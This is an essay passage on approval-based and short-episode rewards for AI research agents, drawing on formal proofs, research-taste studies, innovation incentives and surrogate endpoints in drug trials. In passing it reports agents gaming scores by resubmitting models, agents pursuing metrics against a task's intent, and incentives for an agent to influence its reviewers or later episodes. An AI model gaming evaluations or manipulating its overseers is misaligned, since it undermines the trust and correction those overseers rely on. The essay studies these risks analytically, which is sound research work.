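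FormaTheoria, a system from a team centred on Tsinghua University, formalised four theorems that are steps towards the classification of finite simple groups. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han Yangmei 韩扬眉, 2026) describes the system's continually updated "proof map", which splits each goal into smaller results and records failed routes so that agents don't try them again. One run lasted more than nine days, and the system had to compress its working record hundreds of times over the project. It passed doubtful cases to people.

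These notes work for much the same reason as the best notes in Ought's relay, which gave the next programmer a task they could finish without understanding the whole puzzle. Every Prove2Me card does this, and the agent can use Lean to check whether it has succeeded. Agents can also read far faster than the relay's players, who had ten minutes each. Clear boundaries seem to matter for agents in general. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to work as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

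The Fermat agents kept good records of what they had proved, but they forecast the remaining work poorly. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of a major theorem would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. Later, a step that they had expected to take weeks took a little over two hours. Another agent underestimated the work, allowing a few days for a lemma that depended on a result expected to take months. These forecasts concerned known mathematics and could be checked within days, while an overseer forecasting the progress of original research has much less information to use.

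Hand-over notes also create a problem for short-episode designs, because an agent rewarded only for its own card gains nothing by helping the next agent. Carlsmith gives a similar example of an agent that can take 1 unit for itself or leave 10 for the next day. The designer would have to reward the notes, with something like MONA's approval. Basing that approval on the next agent's progress would be more accurate, but would also give the agent writing the notes a reason to influence what happens after its own episode.

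### What time horizons measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time to measure how long a task an agent can complete. Testers estimate how long each task takes a person, record how often the agent succeeds, and find the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, such as 50%. This length is the agent's "time horizon", which is separate from the horizon of its training. An agent with a 50% time horizon of ten hours would succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person ten hours, however quickly the agent works.

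Chen and colleagues report that METR's measurements show roughly exponential growth across recent generations of models. They treat this as a measured trend rather than a law, because researchers disagree about whether results from different generations are comparable and whether success on test tasks carries over to messier work.

An agent's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of ten hours, and its risk of a fatal mistake is the same for every hour of human work in the task. Its time horizon would then be only about an hour and a half at a 90% success rate, and about nine minutes at 99%. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes could do better. A team can also finish jobs far beyond any one agent's time horizon if it can check each short piece before building on it.

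To calculate a success rate, testers must be able to grade each task when the agent finishes it. They would have to wait about ten years to grade a seed investment, for example. A longer time horizon therefore shows that agents can work competently for longer on tasks that can be graded promptly. It gives little information about how well they make decisions whose results come years later.

### Does research resist decomposition?

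The proofs rule out the broadest version of the claim. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem was original research, and repairing the classification required a new theorem. Agents did much of this work in parallel, including work on parts of the classification where the original plan was wrong.

The tasks that split most cleanly had goals fixed in advance, and an agent could work on one piece without knowing how others would finish theirs. A failed attempt wasted only computing time. Most importantly, correct pieces that fitted together produced a correct whole, and each piece could be checked quickly and reliably. A full build of the Fermat proof, for example, takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores, or about 70 seconds of one core's time per card.

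Feedback in mathematics has often been much slower. When Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a critical gap, and repairing it took about a year. Checking a new result can still take mathematicians months or years. A better way of checking can therefore sometimes greatly shorten a task's feedback delay.

But Lean checks only whether a proof is correct. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Anthropic's result. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true and had found the ideas that proved it.

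The Navier–Stokes agents found new mathematics, but they too relied on a strategy that people had developed. Quanta Magazine traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their approach differed radically from the computer-assisted methods that most of the field was using. By 2023 they had made it work for a version of the Euler equations, but only with an outside force that was not smooth enough for the prize problem. OpenAI's agents overcame that obstacle for Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who used AI models on related problems at the same time, also built on the strategy. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from their unpublished work, but OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw it.

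The part of this research that agents completed in days had a precise goal and a result a computer could check. There was no comparable check for deciding which strategy to pursue, which is the subject of the next section. Martínez-Zoroa introduced the techniques in a 2021 doctoral dissertation, five years before they led to a solution to the prize problem.

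## Research programmes and the early judgement of ideas

Lean can check a proof, but someone still has to decide which theorem is worth proving. A research team has to choose a question, decide after a disappointing year whether to continue, and recognise important results. Whether those decisions were good depends on the value of the work, which may take decades to become clear. Until then, the team has to rely on the opinions of people who know the field. The approval used in MONA is an opinion of this kind, so science offers plenty of evidence about how well approval could guide an AI that does research.

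### Papers that waited decades

In 2004 Anthony van Raan, who studies patterns of citation, used the name "sleeping beauty" for a paper that other researchers barely cite for years and then start citing heavily. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues searched for such papers among more than 22 million in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015). They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the paper fell below that line on the way:

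B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t, ℓ_t is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the peak. A paper whose citations climb steadily has a B of 0. A paper that nobody cites until it receives 20 citations in year 20 has a B of 190.

Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on what physicists now call entanglement is an extreme case, because its citations rose sharply only in the 1990s. Another is Hummers and Offeman's 1958 paper on a method for making graphite oxide, which became very popular about fifty years later, when chemists wanted a way to make graphene. No reviewer in 1958 could have forecast that, however good their judgement, because nobody isolated graphene until 2004. Ke and colleagues found no clear line between sleeping beauties and other papers, since the values of B form a continuous range.

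Delay seems to be worse for unusual work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, looked at papers from 2001 and counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together. The most novel papers were more likely than others to be in the top 1% by citations over 15 years, but not over the first three. A funder who judged long-run influence by three-year citations would therefore undervalue these papers.

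Prizes show a similar lag. Fortunato and colleagues reported in 2014 that about 11% of Nobel Prizes in physics before 1940 came more than 20 years after the discovery, compared with 60% since 1985. But prize committees have a backlog, and colleagues often admire a discovery long before it wins. All of these studies also cover only work that somebody eventually recognised.

### Ideas before and after a hundred hours of work

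People rarely test early opinions of research ideas directly, because someone has to carry out the bad ideas as well as the good ones. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took ideas from their earlier study and paid researchers to carry them out. In the earlier study, experts in language processing had rated ideas from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than ideas from other experts.

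For the new study, 43 researchers each chose a topic and received a random idea on it, 19 of them written by people and 24 by the AI. The researchers didn't know which kind they had. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

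| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the AI's ideas fell much more than those of the human ideas on every measure, and these differences were statistically significant. The human ideas also ended with higher scores on every measure, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance.

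Some of the AI's proposals had impressed reviewers with plans that were too expensive to carry out. One promised to recruit native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers, but the researcher who carried it out had to use another language model as the judge. Researchers replaced human evaluations in this way for six AI ideas, but leaving those ideas out did not change the conclusions. Si and colleagues put more weight on the difference in what reviewers could see before and after the experiments. Beforehand, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and asked whether it would be interesting if it did. Afterwards, they could see that it hadn't beaten a simple alternative, or that it cost too much to run.

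An overseer who approved ideas based on their early scores would have trained an agent to write more ideas like the AI's. Choosing the highest-scoring ideas within each group wouldn't have helped much either, because the correlation between early and late scores was mostly weak. Among the AI's ideas, those reviewers had found most exciting tended to score somewhat worse on excitement afterwards. Nobody had trained this AI to please the reviewers, and training on their scores could have widened the gap.

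All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, which suits a three-month project. The later scores are also opinions, although the reviewers had experimental results to consider. Nobody knows whether any of the projects will matter in ten years.

### Predicting which idea works better

A forecaster could learn from past research instead of relying on a reviewer's impressions. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of published ideas with the same goal, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training. They trained a language model on about 6,000 pairs to predict which idea had scored better on a set of benchmarks, then tested it on pairs published after its knowledge cutoff.

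The trained system was right 77% of the time, while leading models without this training did no better than guessing. On a set of language-processing ideas, the system scored 64.4% and human experts scored 48.9%, about the same as chance. On unpublished ideas, including some written by an AI, the system scored 63.6%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes the same approach with much smaller models and pairs taken from public leaderboards.

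This supports the use of approval as a reward, since a trained forecaster could immediately give a better reward than an expert. The forecaster can learn because benchmark results arrive quickly and the literature already contains thousands of them. No such collection exists for ten-year research programmes with comparable aims and known results. The published record also leaves out most ideas that failed, and a benchmark score is weak evidence of whether the goal was worth pursuing.

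Other researchers have tried to measure that wider judgement, often called research taste. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* introduces TastyBench, which ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations. By that standard, Hummers and Offeman's method would have looked unimportant for decades. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. They matched the broad directions of each field but fell well short on specific approaches. Under this comparison, an excellent idea that nobody else pursued in 2026 would count as a miss.

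### TASTE and the opinions of experts

AI safety research often has no benchmark, because it concerns the behavior of systems that do not exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore uses expert opinion as the ground truth and tests whether AI models can predict it.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, on which other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about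 77% of the time.

Recordings of the discussions show why the experts disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and ease differently. Discussion can fix a misreading straight away, but settling a disagreement about whether a technique will work requires an experiment.

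The best model, Fable 5, matched the experts' choice on 60% of the pairs when it reasoned at length and on 48% when it did not. Almost all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite being warned against it. Some models' estimates also changed by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals were swapped. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

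A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the experts also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and questioned whether that is enough to form a considered opinion. A more basic limit is that nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that scored 100% would reproduce what these researchers believe, including any mistakes they share.

The table compares what these studies use as the right answer and how long it would take to get that answer for a new idea.

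| Study | What counts as right | Wait for a new idea |
|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Experts' opinion of the proposal | Minutes |
| Wen and colleagues | Benchmark results | As long as the experiment takes |
| Si and colleagues | Experts' opinion of the finished project | About three months |
| Zhong and colleagues | What the field publishes next | About a year |
| TastyBench | How fast citations accumulate | Long enough to count them |

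None of these standards comes close to the decades that some of the sleeping beauties needed.

### Ten problems with a quick score

Judgement matters much less when an agent can try an idea and see whether it works. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate program. It then read the other agents' findings and tried again.

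For most faults, the agents tried between 150 and 220 methods. The best method for each fault closed part of the gap to a perfect score, ranging from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never seen and, in most cases, in conversations designed to provoke the fault.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas on seven of the faults, with up to eight hours to develop each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison. The humans could not see a score and revise their ideas, so each idea was a single forecast, while the agents' figure is the best of well over a hundred noisy trials.

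Good initial judgement added little in this setting. When the researchers gave agents a human idea to start from, the final scores were about the same. The agents mostly stuck to the standard approach for each fault, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy followed one earlier paper. Such a narrow search does little harm when agents get their next score in an hour. If every test took a year, five agents would need thirty years to test 150 methods, and the choice of what to try first would matter a great deal.

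A quick score can also mislead. Methods that agents tuned on one benchmark did not transfer to others, so each fault needed three to five benchmarks. A monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026), which describes three similar projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that agents often misunderstood the intent of a task when they had a metric to raise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect slower progress on faults that appear only after days of work. They suggest training forecasters to choose which experiments to run, which would again require judging ideas early.

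Agents are also doing well at designing experiments once someone has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a separate coding agent ran the experiments they designed. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computation as the best expert to reach the same score. Sherburn did not test how well they chose problems. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

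### Why early rewards discourage exploration

Even a fair reward for early results can push a scientist towards safe work. The economist Gustavo Manso explained why in *Motivating Innovation* (2011), using a model in which a worker chooses between a familiar method and a new one in each of two periods. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but the worker learns from trying it and can go back to the familiar method if it fails.

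Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new one has even odds of being useless or of succeeding 80% of the time, so its chance of success in the first year is 40%. A scientist who sticks with the familiar method can expect 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 success over two years. A scientist who tries the new method first, and keeps it only if it works, can expect

0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02

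Exploring is slightly better, and would be much better with more years left to use a discovery. But if the funder drops anyone who fails in the first year, the familiar method yields 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 successes on average and the new one 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72. A scientist who wants to succeed as often as possible will choose the familiar method, although the funder would get more from exploration.

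Manso's solution is to tolerate early failure and pay well for later success. The best contract may even reward early failure, because an exploring scientist fails more often at the start. An idle scientist fails too, but the large payment for later success gives the scientist a reason to work. The scientist also needs to learn promptly how the first attempt went, without being penalised for the result. BoMAI's memory serves a similar purpose, since late results can inform its next proposal without changing a reward it has already received.

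A short-episode agent can't receive the later payment that Manso describes. If its episode lasts one year and only that year's success counts, it compares 0.5 for the familiar method with 0.4 for the new one and never explores. Approval can correct this if the overseer adds a forecast of the second year, which is 0.5 after the familiar method and 0.62 after the new one. The new method then leads by only 1.02 to 1.0, so an overseer who puts its chance of working at 45% instead of 50% will expect a total of about 0.97 and approve the familiar method.

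### Scientists with time to fail

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested this idea on real scientists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, supports biologists for renewable five-year terms. It funds the person instead of a particular project. Its first review is fairly lenient, and a scientist who fails it gets about two more years of reduced support. The main grants of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's funder of medical research, usually last three to five years. They pay for a defined project, and the money stops if reviewers do not renew the grant.

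The researchers compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mainly on NIH-type grants. HHMI picks people who are already doing very well, so a simple comparison would have overstated the benefit of its funding. The researchers therefore estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier record, including publications and citations, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI group. They compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which also removed the effect of any lasting differences between individuals.

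HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for age. The keywords of their papers shifted towards newer topics. Manso's model predicts that people who take bigger risks will have both more hits and more flops. This pattern is harder to explain if HHMI had merely picked rising stars.

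The comparison can't rule that out entirely, because the selectors may have noticed promise that does not appear in a publication record. HHMI also provides generous money and prestige, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from tolerance of failure. Prestige alone could attract citations, although Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) found that an HHMI appointment raised citations to a scientist's existing papers only slightly and briefly. The results also concern a few dozen elite biologists, and giving an average scientist five secure years might mostly produce more flops.

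HHMI's reviewers still make early judgements when they decide whom to appoint and whom to renew, but they judge a person's record over several years, which contains more evidence than a proposal. An AI agent could build such a record too. But if the agent came to work partly for renewal, its incentivized episode would cover the whole term, and it would have a reason to influence the reviewers.

### Science already runs on approval

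A defender of short episodes can reply that scientists have never waited for final outcomes to judge research. Reviewers approve grants before the work begins, and universities appoint people before anyone can assess their best results. Science makes progress anyway, so an AI whose work depends on the same kind of judgement might too.

Reviewers seem able to predict, to some extent, which grants will produce influential research. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 NIH grants. Even among applicants with similar earlier records, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers. The study covered only funded proposals, so it can't show what the rejected ones would have achieved. Boudreau and colleagues (2016) had 142 researchers score 15 medical proposals, and the more novel ones received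 lower scores.

Science can survive mistakes of this kind partly because scientists do not work only for approval. Katalin Karikó spent years trying to turn messenger RNA into medicine while reviewers rejected her grant applications, and in 1995 the University of Pennsylvania demoted her. She kept working, published a key discovery with Drew Weissman in 2005, and shared a Nobel Prize in 2023 after vaccines based on it had reached billions of people. She cared about a result that would take much longer to reach than any grant would last. Short-episode designs deliberately remove that motive, so an agent in her position would have switched to whatever the reviewers liked better.

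The reply also assumes that approval works equally well under much greater pressure. A scientist might write a few proposals a year, and bad results eventually damage their reputation. An agent in training can write thousands and learn which ones score well long before any produces a result.

Human science also has many judges, so an idea that one funder rejects may appeal to another. Research by copies of one AI under one set of overseers would lose some of that variety. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Agents share training data and parameters, and human researchers share biases, so their mistakes tend to be in the same direction. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors too.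 But a team that treats a hundred related studies as independent evidence will become far too confident, even if each study is sound.

I expect approval to work best for the parts of research where forecasters have many past results to learn from, such as choosing between two methods for a known goal.

A designer could bring some of science's variety to the choice of the goal itself by giving agents overseers from rival schools of thought and letting each back a few projects the others reject. Most of those projects would fail, and an evaluator would see little except the failures in the first few years.

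## Drug trials and the use of early measurements in place of late outcomes

Medical researchers also have to judge treatments whose full effects take years to appear, but they often rely on an early measurement, called a surrogate, instead of an expert's opinion. Cancer researchers, for example, might measure whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Doctors and regulators have used surrogates for decades, long enough to compare some of them with the outcomes they were supposed to predict.

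### What a surrogate has to do

It isn't enough for a surrogate to predict the outcome. Patients whose tumours shrink may live longer on average, but a drug that shrinks tumours could also damage the heart. The statistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, therefore proposed a stricter test. For a treatment W, a surrogate S and a final outcome Y, it amounts to

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

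The treatment must affect the final outcome only through the early, or surrogate, measurement. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the forecast of that outcome. The measurement must also be related to the outcome.

One of Prentice's examples is a trial of breast cancer screening that counts advanced cancers instead of deaths. The criterion requires that screened and unscreened women face the same risk of death if they have been diagnosed with advanced cancer, and also that the two groups face the same risk if they have not. Too narrow a definition of "advanced" will exclude some cancers that kill, while too broad a definition will mix cancers with very different risks, and screening may change the mixture.

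Whether a surrogate meets the criterion depends on the treatments in the trial. Prentice points out that blood pressure might work as a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. How much people smoke could be a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking lessons, but would be no use in a trial of a pill meant to prevent the disease.

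*Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* explains that regulators look for two kinds of evidence about a surrogate. The first is that the surrogate predicts the outcome in patients who receive no intervention. The second is that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. This second kind is much harder to get because it requires trials that have run long enough to measure both the surrogate and the outcome.

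### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this prevented deaths. Its researchers enrolled only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the extra beats, so the drugs had worked in every patient as measured by the surrogate. They then randomly assigned the patients to continue with a drug or take a placebo (a dummy pill).

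Journal Watch (1991) reports the final death count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90% on the drugs and 95% on the placebo.

Most of the extra deaths came from disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. There were 43 such deaths on the drugs and 16 on the placebo. The researchers did not know how the drugs caused these deaths, but it must have been in some way that the count of extra heartbeats did not capture. An AI rewarded for each patient's heart rhythm a week after treatment would have learned to prescribe these drugs.

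### What it costs to wait

Waiting for the final outcome avoids this kind of mistake but can discourage people from doing the research at all. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, looked for this effect in cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Companies usually have to show that a new cancer drug lengthens life, which takes longer when patients already live a long time. One trial for advanced prostate cancer took 3 years and had a private sponsor, while another, for prostate cancer that had not spread, took 18 years and relied on public money.

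The researchers divided patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer, and used each group's five-year survival rate as a proxy for how long its trials would need to run. A survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 8.7% fewer trials. Nearly 12,000 trials were for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, compared with about 6,000 for cancers that had not spread. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

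This pattern could have innocent explanations. Early cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities, and even a government concerned only with public health would prefer quicker results. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private trials. Both were less common for cancers with longer survival, but the drop was steeper for private trials. This may be because companies are impatient. Patents may also contribute, because they usually start to run when a company invents a drug, so a long trial leaves fewer years to sell it without competition.

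Regulators have long accepted blood-cell counts and related measurements as evidence that a drug for blood cancer works, so trials can be short even when patients live for years. After adjustment for survival rate, blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers, and the number didn't fall as survival rose. Where patients die quickly, and these measurements save little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers, which counts against the idea that blood cancers are simply easier to study.

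Survival also improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers between 1973 and 2003. Budish and colleagues estimated that if other cancers had improved in the same way, the average patient would have gained about one year of life, or around 890,000 years in total for Americans diagnosed in 2003. They valued this gain at $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion, and called the estimate "rough at best". The estimate assumes that shorter trials explain the difference in progress. Achieving the gain would also require an equally good surrogate for every other cancer, and nobody knows whether such surrogates exist.

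All six drugs that US regulators had approved to prevent cancer depended on either a surrogate or publicly funded trials. An AI that counts only rewards within a short episode would have even less reason than a company to work on prevention, unless its designer could find a good surrogate.

Finding a surrogate can be slow. The publicly funded Framingham Heart Study followed people for decades and identified high blood pressure and high cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. Later trials helped confirm both as surrogates, and most of the drugs that now prevent heart disease reached the market because they lowered blood pressure or cholesterol. A single company would have had little reason to fund the original study, since its competitors could have used the results.

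### Combining several early measurements

If one measurement captures only part of a treatment's effect, several together may capture more. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them into a forecast of the late outcome. Their method needs a new experiment, in which researchers know who received the treatment and have the early measurements, and a set of older records that include both the early measurements and the final outcome. It has three steps:

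1. Use the old records to learn how to predict the outcome Y from the early measurements S and people's background characteristics X. This prediction, μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X], is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated group from that of the treated group.

When chance alone decides who receives the treatment, the estimated long-term effect is

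τ = E[μ(S, X) | treated] − E[μ(S, X) | untreated]

If the prediction is a simple weighted sum of two measurements, this becomes

τ = γ₁·Δ₁ + γ₂·Δ₂

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the treatment's effects on the two measurements, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the weights learned from the old records.

The estimate is correct on average under three assumptions. First, the treated and untreated groups must be alike apart from the treatment, after adjusting for background, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early measurements must together meet Prentice's criterion. Third, people with the same measurements and background must have the same prospects in the old records as in the new experiment, an assumption called comparability. In an example from a World Bank blog, comparability would be doubtful if researchers measured the early effects of job training in Guatemala but used Mexican records to predict later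 employment from early employment.

An invented example shows how the method works and how it can fail. Suppose old records show that each 10-point fall in blood pressure goes with 2 fewer deaths per 100 patients over ten years, and each 1-unit fall in cholesterol with 1.5 fewer. In a six-month trial, a new drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points and cholesterol by 0.4 units more than a placebo. The index then predicts

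(5/10 × 2) + (0.4 × 1.5) = 1.6 fewer deaths per 100 patients

If the new patients differ from those in the records, and blood pressure matters only a quarter as much for them, the real benefit is 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85. Alternatively, suppose the old link holds but the drug also kills 2 patients in 100 in a way that neither measurement detects.

| What is true of the new drug | Estimate after six months | Real effect over ten years |
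|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 1.6 fewer deaths | 1.6 fewer deaths |
| Blood pressure matters a quarter as much (comparability fails) | 1.6 fewer deaths | 0.85 fewer deaths |
| The drug also kills 2 in 100 by another route (Prentice's criterion fails) | 1.6 fewer deaths | 0.4 more deaths |

The trial looks the same in all three cases. Enrolling more patients would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the truth. Athey and colleagues prove that the old records and the new experiment, even combined, are not enough to test whether the assumptions hold. Testing them requires final outcomes for people who received the treatment.

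### Eighteen months of data and nine years of employment

Athey and colleagues had late outcomes for a job-training programme that California ran for welfare recipients in the 1980s. In Riverside, where staff encouraged people to take any job they could find, the programme raised the average employment rate over the next nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set these results aside and tried to predict them from Riverside's early data. They built the index from records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego.

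The table compares the index with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the average effect so far will continue. Both columns show the estimated effect on employment in percentage points.

| Data available | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the simple method overestimated it for years. The index was much more accurate because the records from the other places showed how strongly early employment predicted later employment. After 18 months, its estimate was within half a percentage point of the nine-year result.

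Technology companies often use something close to the simple method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes the "autosurrogate", in which a company estimates the long-run effect on a metric from the early effect on the same metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. In Riverside, a conversion factor of about 0.55 would have corrected the 18-month figure, but knowing that factor in advance would have required earlier results from similar programmes.

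The assumptions held up less well than the estimate. With 18 months of data, the researchers found no clear violation of Prentice's criterion, but comparability failed because people in Riverside had slightly different long-term prospects from people elsewhere with the same early record. The difference was small enough that the estimate still came close. Without assuming comparability at all, however, the researchers could have concluded only that the effect lay somewhere between a loss of 7.6 percentage points and a gain of 19.4.

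Researchers also needed nine years of data to establish that 18 months were enough. Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a library of indices that have passed such tests, so that later programmes of the same kind can use them immediately. Such a library would suit work that is repeated in similar forms, such as job training, better than a research programme that is the first of its kind.

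### How often the approved drugs lengthen life

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious conditions on weaker evidence than it normally requires. According to *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* (2026), full approval requires a surrogate that is known to predict a benefit to patients, while accelerated approval requires only one that is reasonably likely to do so. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA has approved more than 300 drugs this way.

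Many cancer drugs approved on surrogate measurements have not been shown to help people live longer. ecancer's *Accelerated cancer drug approvals deliver limited survival gains at high cost* (2025) reports on a study of 178,000 patients who received such drugs between 2012 and 2020 and were covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Later evidence showed a survival benefit for fewer than half of the drugs, and a small number of drugs accounted for most of the years of life gained. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026), a paper on prostate cancer, cites a review of cancer drugs approved on surrogates, only 14% of which had later shown a survival benefit.

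The drugs without a proven benefit in these percentages include some that nobody has tested for survival, so not all of them have been shown to fail. Of 392 US cancer-drug approvals between 2006 and 2023, 87 rested on survival data, and researchers had since tested fewer than half of the remaining 305 for an effect on survival. Some drugs may also improve patients' lives without lengthening them.

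The missing confirmatory trials are a problem in themselves. According to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, the study behind the Medicare figures, companies had not completed these trials for nearly half of the uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020. Surrogates are also common outside accelerated approval. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogates.

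Germany's institute for assessing treatments looks at how closely treatments' effects on a surrogate have correlated with their effects on survival or quality of life in past trials. It considers the surrogate highly reliable only if the low end of the correlation's margin of error is at least 0.85. This standard is demanding, though a correlation of exactly 0.85 would still leave 28% of the variation in the final effects unexplained. According to the prostate cancer paper, researchers should also validate a surrogate separately for each class of drug, which is a practical application of Prentice's point about particular treatments.

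### When an agent optimises the surrogate

A surrogate is less reliable when the treatment is unlike those in the records, and an AI agent may have good reason to propose such treatments. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company whose records come from informative advertisements, where people who clicked often bought the product. If the company then tries a misleading advertisement that attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, an index based on clicks will overestimate sales.

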